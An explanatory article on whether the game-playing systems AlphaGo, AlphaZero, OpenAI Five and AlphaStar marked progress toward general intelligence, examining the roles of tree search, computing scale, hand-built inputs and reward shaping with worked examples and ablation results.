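# Were AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar steps towards general intelligence, or narrow, compute-heavy search?

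## The four game-playing systems and the skeptical reading of them

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games for about as long as the field has existed, because games have fixed rules, a winner, and strong human players to measure a program against. Between 2016 and 2019, four AI systems beat leading players or reached the top ranks in games that had mostly been too hard for earlier programs. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five.

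Hardly anyone disputed the four systems' scores, but observers disagreed about what they meant. Some took them as steps towards general intelligence, which here means the ability to handle many unfamiliar tasks without being rebuilt or retrained at length for each. Skeptics saw four narrow systems, each good only at the task or small family of tasks its makers built and trained it for. They attributed the results to search, scale and hand-built setups, and so considered them weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

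### What the systems did

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Until AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs played at amateur level, according to DeepMind's short project history, *AlphaGo*. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had won a match against a professional. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), described this as a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted".

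AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but its successors did not use them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from the rules alone and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero followed that December and extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses in 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match against Stockfish, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The program also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. All of these opponents were machines because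 the best programs had already overtaken human champions in all three games.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, with each player controlling one "hero". Most of the map is hidden, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy's base. OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks, one per hero. In June 2018 it was beating amateur teams, but that August it lost two matches against professionals at The International, the game's annual championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021).

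StarCraft II is a war game, usually played one against one. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and scouts an opponent whose moves are mostly hidden. Players choose one of three "races" with different units. In December 2018 AlphaStar, playing one race on one map, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), covers all these games. By October 2019 a new version could play all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that this version played anonymously on the game's public server, where it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each race and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. This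 is a different kind of result from beating a world champion.

### The vocabulary

All four systems used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes behaviour more likely when it leads to higher reward. For AlphaZero, a win counted as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one. It began by moving at random, and over millions of games it became more likely to choose moves that tended to come before wins. Learning this way is harder when the result comes much later. A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions for each hero and ends in a single win or loss, so OpenAI used reward shaping, which meant adding hand-chosen intermediate rewards for things like collecting resources.

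The practice games came from self-play, in which a system plays against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so nearly every improvement is tested immediately. But a system that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 post on the finished system, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without getting stronger. The usual remedy is to play against a mixture of old versions.

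Self-play needs a simulator, a program that reproduces the task's rules exactly, so that the task can be run many times, quickly and in parallel. A short program can simulate Go, and the game software itself is the simulator for Dota 2 and StarCraft II. But nobody has an exact simulator for a robot hand screwing the cap onto a bottle, because the details of touch are hard to model.

Training changes a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers determine its output. A policy network takes in the situation and gives a probability for each possible action. A value network estimates how likely the player is to win from that situation. Given a Go position, the policy network might assign 40% to one point, 25% to another and almost nothing to most of the rest, while the value network might put Black's chance of winning at 60%. AlphaGo had separate policy and value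 networks, while AlphaZero had one network with both outputs.

AlphaGo and AlphaZero chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the move that the policy network rated highest. The search looks ahead by growing a tree of possible moves, and it spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far. In the example, the program would follow the 40% move and the 25% move several turns deep, use the value network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spend more time on whichever line looked better. If the 40% move turned out to lose a large group of stones six turns later, the program would play the 25% move instead.

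Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. In the standard formula, a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Only the gaps are meaningful, so ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. OpenAI used a similar scale called TrueSkill, on which a gap of about 8.3 points corresponded to winning 80% of games.

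Researchers can use ratings to test which parts of a system matter. In an ablation, they remove one component to measure what it contributed. Vinyals and colleagues ran a series of ablations on AlphaStar, training cut-down versions on a single map. They left out one ingredient at a time, such as the human game records or some of the specialised sparring partners, and compared the resulting players' ratings. These tests measure what a part adds when everything else is in place, but not how the system would have fared if its designers had worked without that part from the start.

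Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do better on another. What carries over may be the trained agent, only the algorithm that trained it, or only the engineering around that algorithm. AlphaZero's algorithm, which Silver and colleagues call "general" in their paper's title, moved from Go to chess and shogi almost unchanged. But they trained a separate instance for each game, and the one that had mastered chess could not play Go.

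### The skeptical reading, taken apart

People who shared the skeptical reading did not all hold it for the same reasons. It contains at least four claims.

1. *The strength came from search.* AlphaZero did not just glance at a board and move. By Silver and colleagues' own comparison it examined tens of thousands of moves per decision, where a grandmaster examines hundreds. On this view AlphaGo and AlphaZero are heirs of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second, and their kind of lookahead works only where a program has the exact rules.

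2. *Computing power, and more practice than any person could have, bought the results.* OpenAI Five went through about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. The computer scientist David Duvenaud described the methods behind such game bots as "almost a blast from the past", with more computation thrown at them, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

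3. *People shaped the task, the inputs and the rewards by hand.* OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, received the state of the game as lists of numbers instead of a picture on a screen, and left some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, to scripts that people had written. If so, part of the skill on display belonged to the engineers.

4. *What the systems learned did not carry over to open-ended tasks*, the kind with no fixed rules, no agreed score and no simulator. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that all the game results had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

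People use "search" to mean either lookahead while choosing a move or the trial and error of training, which can be described as a search through possible strategies. AlphaGo and AlphaZero did both. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did only the second. Their networks went straight from observations to an action, and OpenAI (2018) stated that its agents "do not use search". If "search" means lookahead, the claim that these systems are search applies to at most two of the four. Someone who calls all four "just search" must mean trial and error in training, and is then making the claim about computing power and practice.

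The claims are also fairly independent of one another, and no system fits all of them equally well. OpenAI Five is a poor example of the search claim but probably the best example of the claim about computing power. AlphaZero relied heavily on lookahead but had very little hand-shaping beyond the rules of each game.

Only the claim about carrying over bears directly on general intelligence. The others concern how the systems got strong, and they need a further argument to support the conclusion "weak evidence". The need for that argument is easy to miss in the case of computing power. OpenAI (2019) reported that its team had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms for Dota 2 and found instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". A skeptic can take that as an admission, but one can equally well conclude that if scale was enough for a problem the team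 had thought out of reach, more scale might be enough for others.

On the opposite reading, the important fact was that general-purpose learning methods, with little or no built-in knowledge of the game, had reached the top much sooner than experts had expected, and that one algorithm had done it in several games. Games were, on this view, a convenient place to develop methods that would later work elsewhere. Hassabis (2026) still argues this in *From games to biology and beyond*, and dates the modern era of AI from the Seoul match.

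The disagreement mattered because people cited the same results for and against the view that human-level AI was near. A Go victory ten years ahead of expectations seems a reason to bring other forecasts forward only if the progress behind it was on something broader than Go. Within months of Lee's defeat, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* took the hopeful view, describing self-play as possibly the "beating heart of any intelligent system". Two years later, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, speaking to Quanta Magazine about AlphaZero, saw "a huge gulf" between real thinking and what AI then did.

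The teams that built the systems were more careful than some of their admirers, and none claimed to have built a general intelligence. Silver and colleagues wrote in the 2018 AlphaZero paper that AI systems often fail when given "even slightly modified tasks", and presented their work as a step towards overcoming the problem. OpenAI said in 2018 that it hoped systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general". After the win over OG, Berner and colleagues noted that one showmatch "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges human players can present, which was why they opened the system to the public. Vinyals and colleagues said only that AlphaStar's learning methods were applicable to other complex domains "in principle". These claims are about methods and where they might lead, so showing that AlphaZero was not a general intelligence does not refute them.

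## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, and what search added

Of the four systems, only AlphaGo and AlphaZero looked ahead while choosing a move, so the claim that the strength came from search depends on them. As Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2020), chess programs since the 1950s had combined a search, which works through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores each resulting position. Deep Blue worked this way. This method did badly in Go, which has too many legal moves to work through and for which nobody could write a good evaluation function.

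Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, offered a way round the second difficulty. Early versions evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. Go programs became much stronger, but then stayed at strong amateur level for years. Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs when AlphaGo arrived, both used this method. DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it.

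### How DeepMind built AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe four stages.

1. *Imitating people.* The team trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. Training raised the probability that the network gave to whatever move the human had made. On positions it had not seen, the network then predicted the human move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier work by other groups. The team also trained a much cruder policy, which was right only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to pick a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

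2. *Refinement by self-play.* A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The refined network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games.

3. *A value network.* When the team trained this network on human games, it memorised them: consecutive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, after which the two errors were almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

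4. *Tree search.* During a match, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations per move. A simulation walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches the edge, and may add a new position there. The imitation network supplies a probability for each move from that position. AlphaGo then evaluates the position by taking the average of two numbers, the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout, which is a fast game to the end using the crude policy. The result goes back up the path and updates the average for every move along it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

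AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network was still useful because it produced the games used to train the value network.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had larger networks. Its value network also learned from fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself.

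### The rule that steers the search

At every position in the tree, a simulation has to pick a move to follow. It picks the one with the highest total of

Q + *c* · P · √(N of the parent) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and *c* is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The number under the square root counts visits to the position from which the move starts. A move can earn attention by doing well so far (high Q), or by looking promising to the network and having had few visits.

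Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and *c* is 1. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and Q = 0.52, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.062, and its total is 0.582. Move B has P = 0.05, 4 visits and Q = 0.50, so its bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.1, and its total is 0.600. The search tries B, although the network gave B a tenth of A's probability and B's average is lower.

If B's average stays at 0.50, B gets two simulations before A's total is higher again. If those simulations find something good, B's Q rises and it keeps getting visits. In an example from Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the network favours a move because it wins a pawn, but the simulations find a dangerous reply, so the move's Q falls and the visits shift to a safer alternative.

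The policy network therefore only sets the starting priorities. With enough simulations the bonus shrinks and Q decides.

### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced most of this machinery. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of who will win, and it does no rollouts. Training starts from random weights and repeats a loop:

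1. The program plays against itself. For every move it runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network.
2. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written *π*, and the eventual result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to *π* and *v* comes closer to *z*.
4. The adjusted network guides the next games, provided that it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

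The quantity that training makes smaller is

*loss* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *k*‖*θ*‖²

In the first term, if the network put the position at 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while an estimate of 0.9 would give 0.01. The middle term, summed over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search split its visits 70–30 between two moves, the term is about 0.95 when the network gave them probabilities of 30% and 70%, and about 0.61 when it gave them 70% and 30%. The last term penalises large weights *θ*, which helps to prevent the kind of memorising that spoiled the first value network.

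AlphaGo Zero's training loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it. The network learns to predict the result of 1,600 simulations without running them, and the next search starts from those better predictions. So search both chooses moves during a match and produces the training targets. People who argue about whether the program is "just search" often consider only its role in matches.

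Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves with 54.3% accuracy, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours.

### What AlphaZero changed for chess and shogi

Go happens to suit the kind of network DeepMind used, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. The rules of Go are the same at every point, and they concern neighbouring stones. In chess, pawns move only forwards, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues (2017) made few changes to deal with this:

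- *Draws.* AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting draws, where AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning.
- *Symmetry.* A Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples out of one. AlphaZero does without it, even in Go.
- *Updating.* AlphaZero keeps a single network that it updates continually, and drops the 55% test.
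- *Settings.* AlphaGo Zero's designers had tuned its search settings for Go. AlphaZero used one group of settings for all three games, apart from the random noise that makes self-play more varied, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. Because a chess move involves both a piece and a destination, the team laid out 4,672 possible moves as a stack of 73 boards, each for one type of move, such as "three squares north-east". A plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength and trained a little more slowly, so the encoding made little difference.

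### What search was worth in Go

The tournament in Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper included a player that did no search and played whichever move the fully trained network rated highest. This player had an Elo rating of 3,055. The same network with search, at five seconds a move, had a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was rated 3,144.

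The gap between the network alone and the full program is 2,130 points. By the standard formula, the full program's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−2130/400)), or about 0.999995, which means that the network alone would take roughly one game in 211,000. (The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would make it one game in about 200. But it also equates a lead of 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and only base 10 gives that.)

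The figure of 211,000 games is an extrapolation, since nobody played that many. The rating scale predicted results well over smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89. The 2,130-point gap comes from a chain of results between players of intermediate strength, and the formula is valid only if these results can simply be added together. Silver and colleagues warned that ratings from games among related programs come out unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee in the calculation. It is safe to conclude that the network alone would almost never beat the full program, but its exact win rate is a guess.

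The 2,130-point gap doesn't measure search's share of the program's skill either. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so dividing the gap by the program's rating of 5,185 doesn't show that search supplied 41%. The search would also have been far weaker without the network.

Skeptics can fairly point out that the network without search would have stood little chance against AlphaGo Lee, the program that won in Seoul. Its rating was 684 Elo points lower, which implies about one win in 50 games. Without search, AlphaGo would not have beaten a world champion in 2016, and probably not in 2017 either.

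Without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten a professional 5–0. That gap gives the network an expected score of about 0.37 against AlphaGo Fan, which did search, using 176 graphics processors. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo Fan beat, was rated 2,908 on the scale to which DeepMind tied these numbers. The network alone never played a human, so its professional standing is inferred from games between programs. Still, even without search, it was apparently somewhere near a European champion in strength.

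The 2016 paper has a fuller set of ablations. Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo apart and ran the variants against each other on one machine at five seconds a move:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| No value network (positions judged by rollouts only) | 2,416 |
| No rollouts (positions judged by value network only) | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
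| Search with rollouts, no policy network and no value network | 1,457 |
| Imitation policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing any one component lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 470 to 810 Elo points. The value network and the rollouts both evaluated positions, but the program was much stronger with both than with either alone. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two were complementary.

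The bottom two rows are the most relevant to the search claim. Search without the large networks, which is close to the older recipe, was slightly weaker than the policy network without search, and the network won 78% of their direct games. If lookahead had been the source of AlphaGo's strength, the older programs should already have had most of that strength, but Crazy Stone, the strongest of them in this tournament, rated 1,929. The complete AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, nearly all of which also used search.

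More search made AlphaGo stronger. Its Elo rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. Spreading the search over 176 graphics processors raised it to 3,140, but going from 176 to 280 added only 28 points. Changes to the network's design had effects of a similar size. In tests on AlphaGo Zero with the search held fixed, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

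This evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of search, because AlphaGo Zero's network scored its 3,055 points without searching but had learned from search results. The clearest case of a Go player that used no tree search in training or play is the self-play policy network of 2016. It learned first from human moves and then from the results of games it played without lookahead. It won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program of good amateur rank that ran 100,000 simulations per move. That was a large improvement on the 11% won by the best earlier network trained only on human games, but it was still a long way from professional play. The 2016 network and AlphaGo Zero's also differed in size, design and length of training, so the improvement between them is not all due to search.

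### Fewer positions than Stockfish

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions a second. According to Silver and colleagues, it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and 40,000 shogi positions a second to Elmo's 35 million. These counts do not support the claim that the programs won by brute force, as Deep Blue had. AlphaZero could win with fewer positions because its network steered it away from most of the moves that Stockfish had to check.

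AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did not necessarily use less computation. Passing a position through a large network takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's 2017 evaluation function, which added up hand-weighted features such as material and king safety. AlphaZero also ran on specialised chips.

The two programs also searched differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the score of the best line back to the current position. If the evaluation function badly misjudges one position, that error can decide the move. AlphaZero averages over all the positions below a move, so the network's mistakes tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues offered this as the reason such search works well with neural networks. Before AlphaZero, chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta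 programs, and alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluation functions. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

AlphaZero was unusually good at search, and its advantage grew as it searched longer, which partly supports the skeptics. But it searched well because of what it had learned.

### Chess networks that play without lookahead

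Later researchers have measured the effect of search in chess more cleanly, by fixing a network and varying only the number of simulations. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style network in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, then played it against Stockfish 13 at fixed strengths. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. Most of the benefit came from a modest amount of search, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems win by brute force.

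Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared AlphaZero's chess network with and without search. The network rated 1,777 when it played its policy's top move, 1,992 when it tried each legal move and chose the one whose resulting position had the best value, and 2,470 when it searched with 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, rated 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858 in the same test. The second method looks one move ahead, so it is not entirely without search.

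Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. They used the engine Stockfish to score the legal moves in every position from 10 million human games, then trained the network to predict those roughly 15 billion scores. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

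Two details weaken the claim a little. The same network rated only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that this may be because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish occasional tactical slips more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it saw only the current position and could switch between winning plans. When all of its top five moves looked certain to win, and Stockfish agreed, the team let Stockfish choose among them.

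The strongest networks of this kind in 2026 come from the Leela project. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how squares relate for different pieces. It rated 2,374 with one pass through the network per move, against 2,299 for the DeepMind network, and used about a fiftieth of the computation. Scoring every legal move raised its rating to 2,466.

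Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then tried to improve the same network by self-play without search in training. Their best version gained about 17 points, with an error margin of 8. They expected that some of the gain was luck, because they tried many versions and reported the best.

These networks are sometimes called grandmaster-level, but Miłosz and colleagues decline to use the term. The evidence from play against humans consists of fast online games and a 5–0 record against one player rated above 2,100, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports. Online ratings are well above ratings from face-to-face tournaments, and no one has tested any of the networks at the slow time controls required for grandmaster titles.

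The networks are also weak in the way you would expect of players that cannot look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues gave the Leela network positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% when the mate took one move, 92.6% when it took three and 58.0% when it took five. Training the network on puzzles raised its puzzle scores but lowered its playing strength in actual games by about 260 points.

The strong searchless chess networks all learned from programs that search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy network learns to match the visit counts from tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. The Chessformer network was trained on data from games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move, and the DeepMind network learned from Stockfish. A skeptic could argue that these networks' strength still comes from search, done when the training data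 was generated instead of during play.

A network that learns from the results of search has still learned something general about chess if it can then play strongly in positions nobody has searched. Miłosz and colleagues also cite studies that found signs of these networks working out future moves internally. If they do, there is no sharp boundary between judging a position and searching from it.

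Lookahead still matters at the highest level of chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from an April 2026 computer chess list of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, and both programs search. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network. Better networks also still help. When Monroe and colleagues put the Chessformer network into the full Leela program, it gained over 100 points at each time control they tried, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

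The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one skeptics made. Search was necessary for play beyond the best humans, and AlphaZero's network also learned from the search's results. But search was not sufficient, since Go programs had searched in much the same way for a decade without getting near professional strength.

### What the designers built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting from random play with no knowledge of the game except the rules. That is fair for chess and Go strategy, but "the rules" covers a good deal of built-in knowledge, most of which DeepMind's papers list.

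| Built in by hand | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules, used to simulate moves and score finished games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A network shaped to fit the board's grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records of human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made inputs about tactics | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made patterns for fast rollouts | Yes | No | No |
| The board's symmetries | Yes | Yes | No |
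| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Besides the positions of the stones, AlphaGo's inputs included how many empty points surrounded each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would win a "ladder", a running chase that can cross the whole board. When Silver and colleagues gave the policy network only the most basic inputs, a version of AlphaGo using it won 15% of its games against the standard version. AlphaGo Zero had to work out ladders for itself, and did so only late in training, though human beginners learn them early.

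AlphaGo Zero's inputs were the current stones, the previous seven positions and whose turn it was. To teach the program a different game, Silver and colleagues wrote, someone would have to replace the rules, the scoring method, the grid and the symmetries. For chess and shogi, AlphaZero's designers replaced the rules and the grid and dropped the symmetries. They also added inputs for special rules, such as castling and repeated positions, and a maximum length, after which a game counted as a draw. This is a short list compared with Stockfish's opening books, tables of solved endgames and decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge.

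The researchers' list of the human knowledge built into the system leaves out the tree search, which they treated as part of a general method. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that it belongs on the list. His argument has some merit, because the network did not discover that it should consider its opponent's replies or average over many lines of play. People designed that procedure, and it suits games in which two players take turns, both see everything, and one wins what the other loses. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applied most directly to games of this kind.

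AlphaZero depended on the exact rules of the game more heavily than their single row in the table suggests. It needed them for every step of its lookahead and to generate the practice games from which it learned. Even a network that chooses moves without search was trained using programs that had to simulate moves. DeepMind later partly relaxed this requirement with MuZero, which learned its own model of the game and used it for search.

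## How OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were built, and what people set by hand

Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not look ahead while playing, so "search" describes them only in the sense of trial and error during training. Each system fed its observations into a neural network that gave every available action a probability. The system then chose an action at random according to those probabilities and repeated the process a fraction of a second later.

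Searching ahead would have been hard in either game. OpenAI said in 2018 that the Dota 2 software takes milliseconds to compute one tick of the game clock, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine, and that a game lasts about 80,000 ticks. Much of the map is also hidden, so a program would have to guess the position it was searching from. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that search is hard in StarCraft II because it needs a model of the game, and the available models are imperfect.

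*AI and Wargaming* (2020) also describes AlphaStar as having no search-based planning, and suggests that its network learned some planning by itself. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, provides better evidence of learned planning. Berner and colleagues trained small extra networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's memory, such as whether a given hero would soon help to destroy a given building. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance that two heroes would destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell to zero after enemy heroes chased them away. So the network's memory held information about the next minute or two of play, although nothing in the program made it compare possible futures.

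OpenAI Five used lookahead only before the game began, when teams in Dota 2 take turns picking heroes. OpenAI computed the agent's estimated chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups, and a short program then chose the hero that led to the best result, assuming the opponents made their best replies.

### How OpenAI trained its Dota 2 team

OpenAI Five used a separate copy of the same network to control each of its five heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. A player needs this memory because enemies often move out of sight. Each copy had its own memory, and part of its input identified the hero it controlled.

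The network acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. It received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and typically chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Each action combined a basic command, such as "attack" or "cast this spell", with details such as which unit or spot to aim at.

The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which already existed when the project began. It worked roughly as follows:

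1. Thousands of copies of the game ran in parallel, with the network playing both sides. After every 34 seconds or so of play, each copy sent off a record of what had happened.
2. The network had a second output, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training compared this estimate with what followed. The difference, called the advantage and written *A*, was positive if things had gone better than the network expected.
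3. Training made actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
4. PPO limited how far a single batch of practice could push the network.

The limit in step 4 works through the ratio ρ between the new probability of an action and the probability it had when the network played it. Training tries to increase

min( ρ · *A*, clip(ρ) · *A* )

where clip(ρ) forces the ratio to stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the network gave "attack" a probability of 0.10 and the attack went well, with *A* = 1. Raising the probability to 0.12 raises the score to 1.2. Raising it to 0.20 leaves the score at 1.2, so this piece of practice gives no reason to go further. The cap matters because one lucky attack is weak evidence, and because the practice comes from a slightly older version of the network.

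The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older versions. OpenAI kept a score for each old version and lowered it whenever the current network beat that version, so easy opponents came up less often. The team also randomly varied the heroes' starting health, speed, gold and other properties. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot had beaten other programs but played poorly against people until the team added such variations.

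### The reward table

For its reward shaping, OpenAI wrote a table of intermediate rewards at the start of the project, based on the team's own familiarity with the game, and changed it little afterwards. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
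| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |

Berner and colleagues set the reward for a kill at −0.6 because killing also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the total would otherwise have been too high.

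Suppose a hero makes a kill 20 minutes into the game and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. (These amounts are invented, and the example ignores the health that both sides lost in the fight.) The calculation has four parts:

- *The table.* The gold is worth 300 × 0.006 = 1.8 and the experience 400 × 0.002 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 2.0.
- *The clock.* Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events produce far more gold and experience than early ones. To keep these from dominating, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 20 minutes the factor is 0.36, which leaves 0.72.
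- *Team spirit.* This setting, which OpenAI raised from 0.3 to 1 during training, fixed how much the heroes shared. At 0.3, the killer receives 70% of its own reward plus 30% of the team's average: 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.144, or about 0.55. Each teammate receives about 0.04. At 1, all five receive 0.144.
- *The other side.* OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. The dead hero's −1 shrinks to −0.36, an average of −0.072 over its team, and subtracting this adds 0.072 to every hero on the killer's team.

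The killer ends up with about 0.62, so a win is worth about eight such kills. The table specified that gold, kills and buildings were valuable, but the network had to learn how to get them and when to give up one for another.

A shaped reward can also mislead. Berner and colleagues found by accident that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. They believed training had not found this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose.

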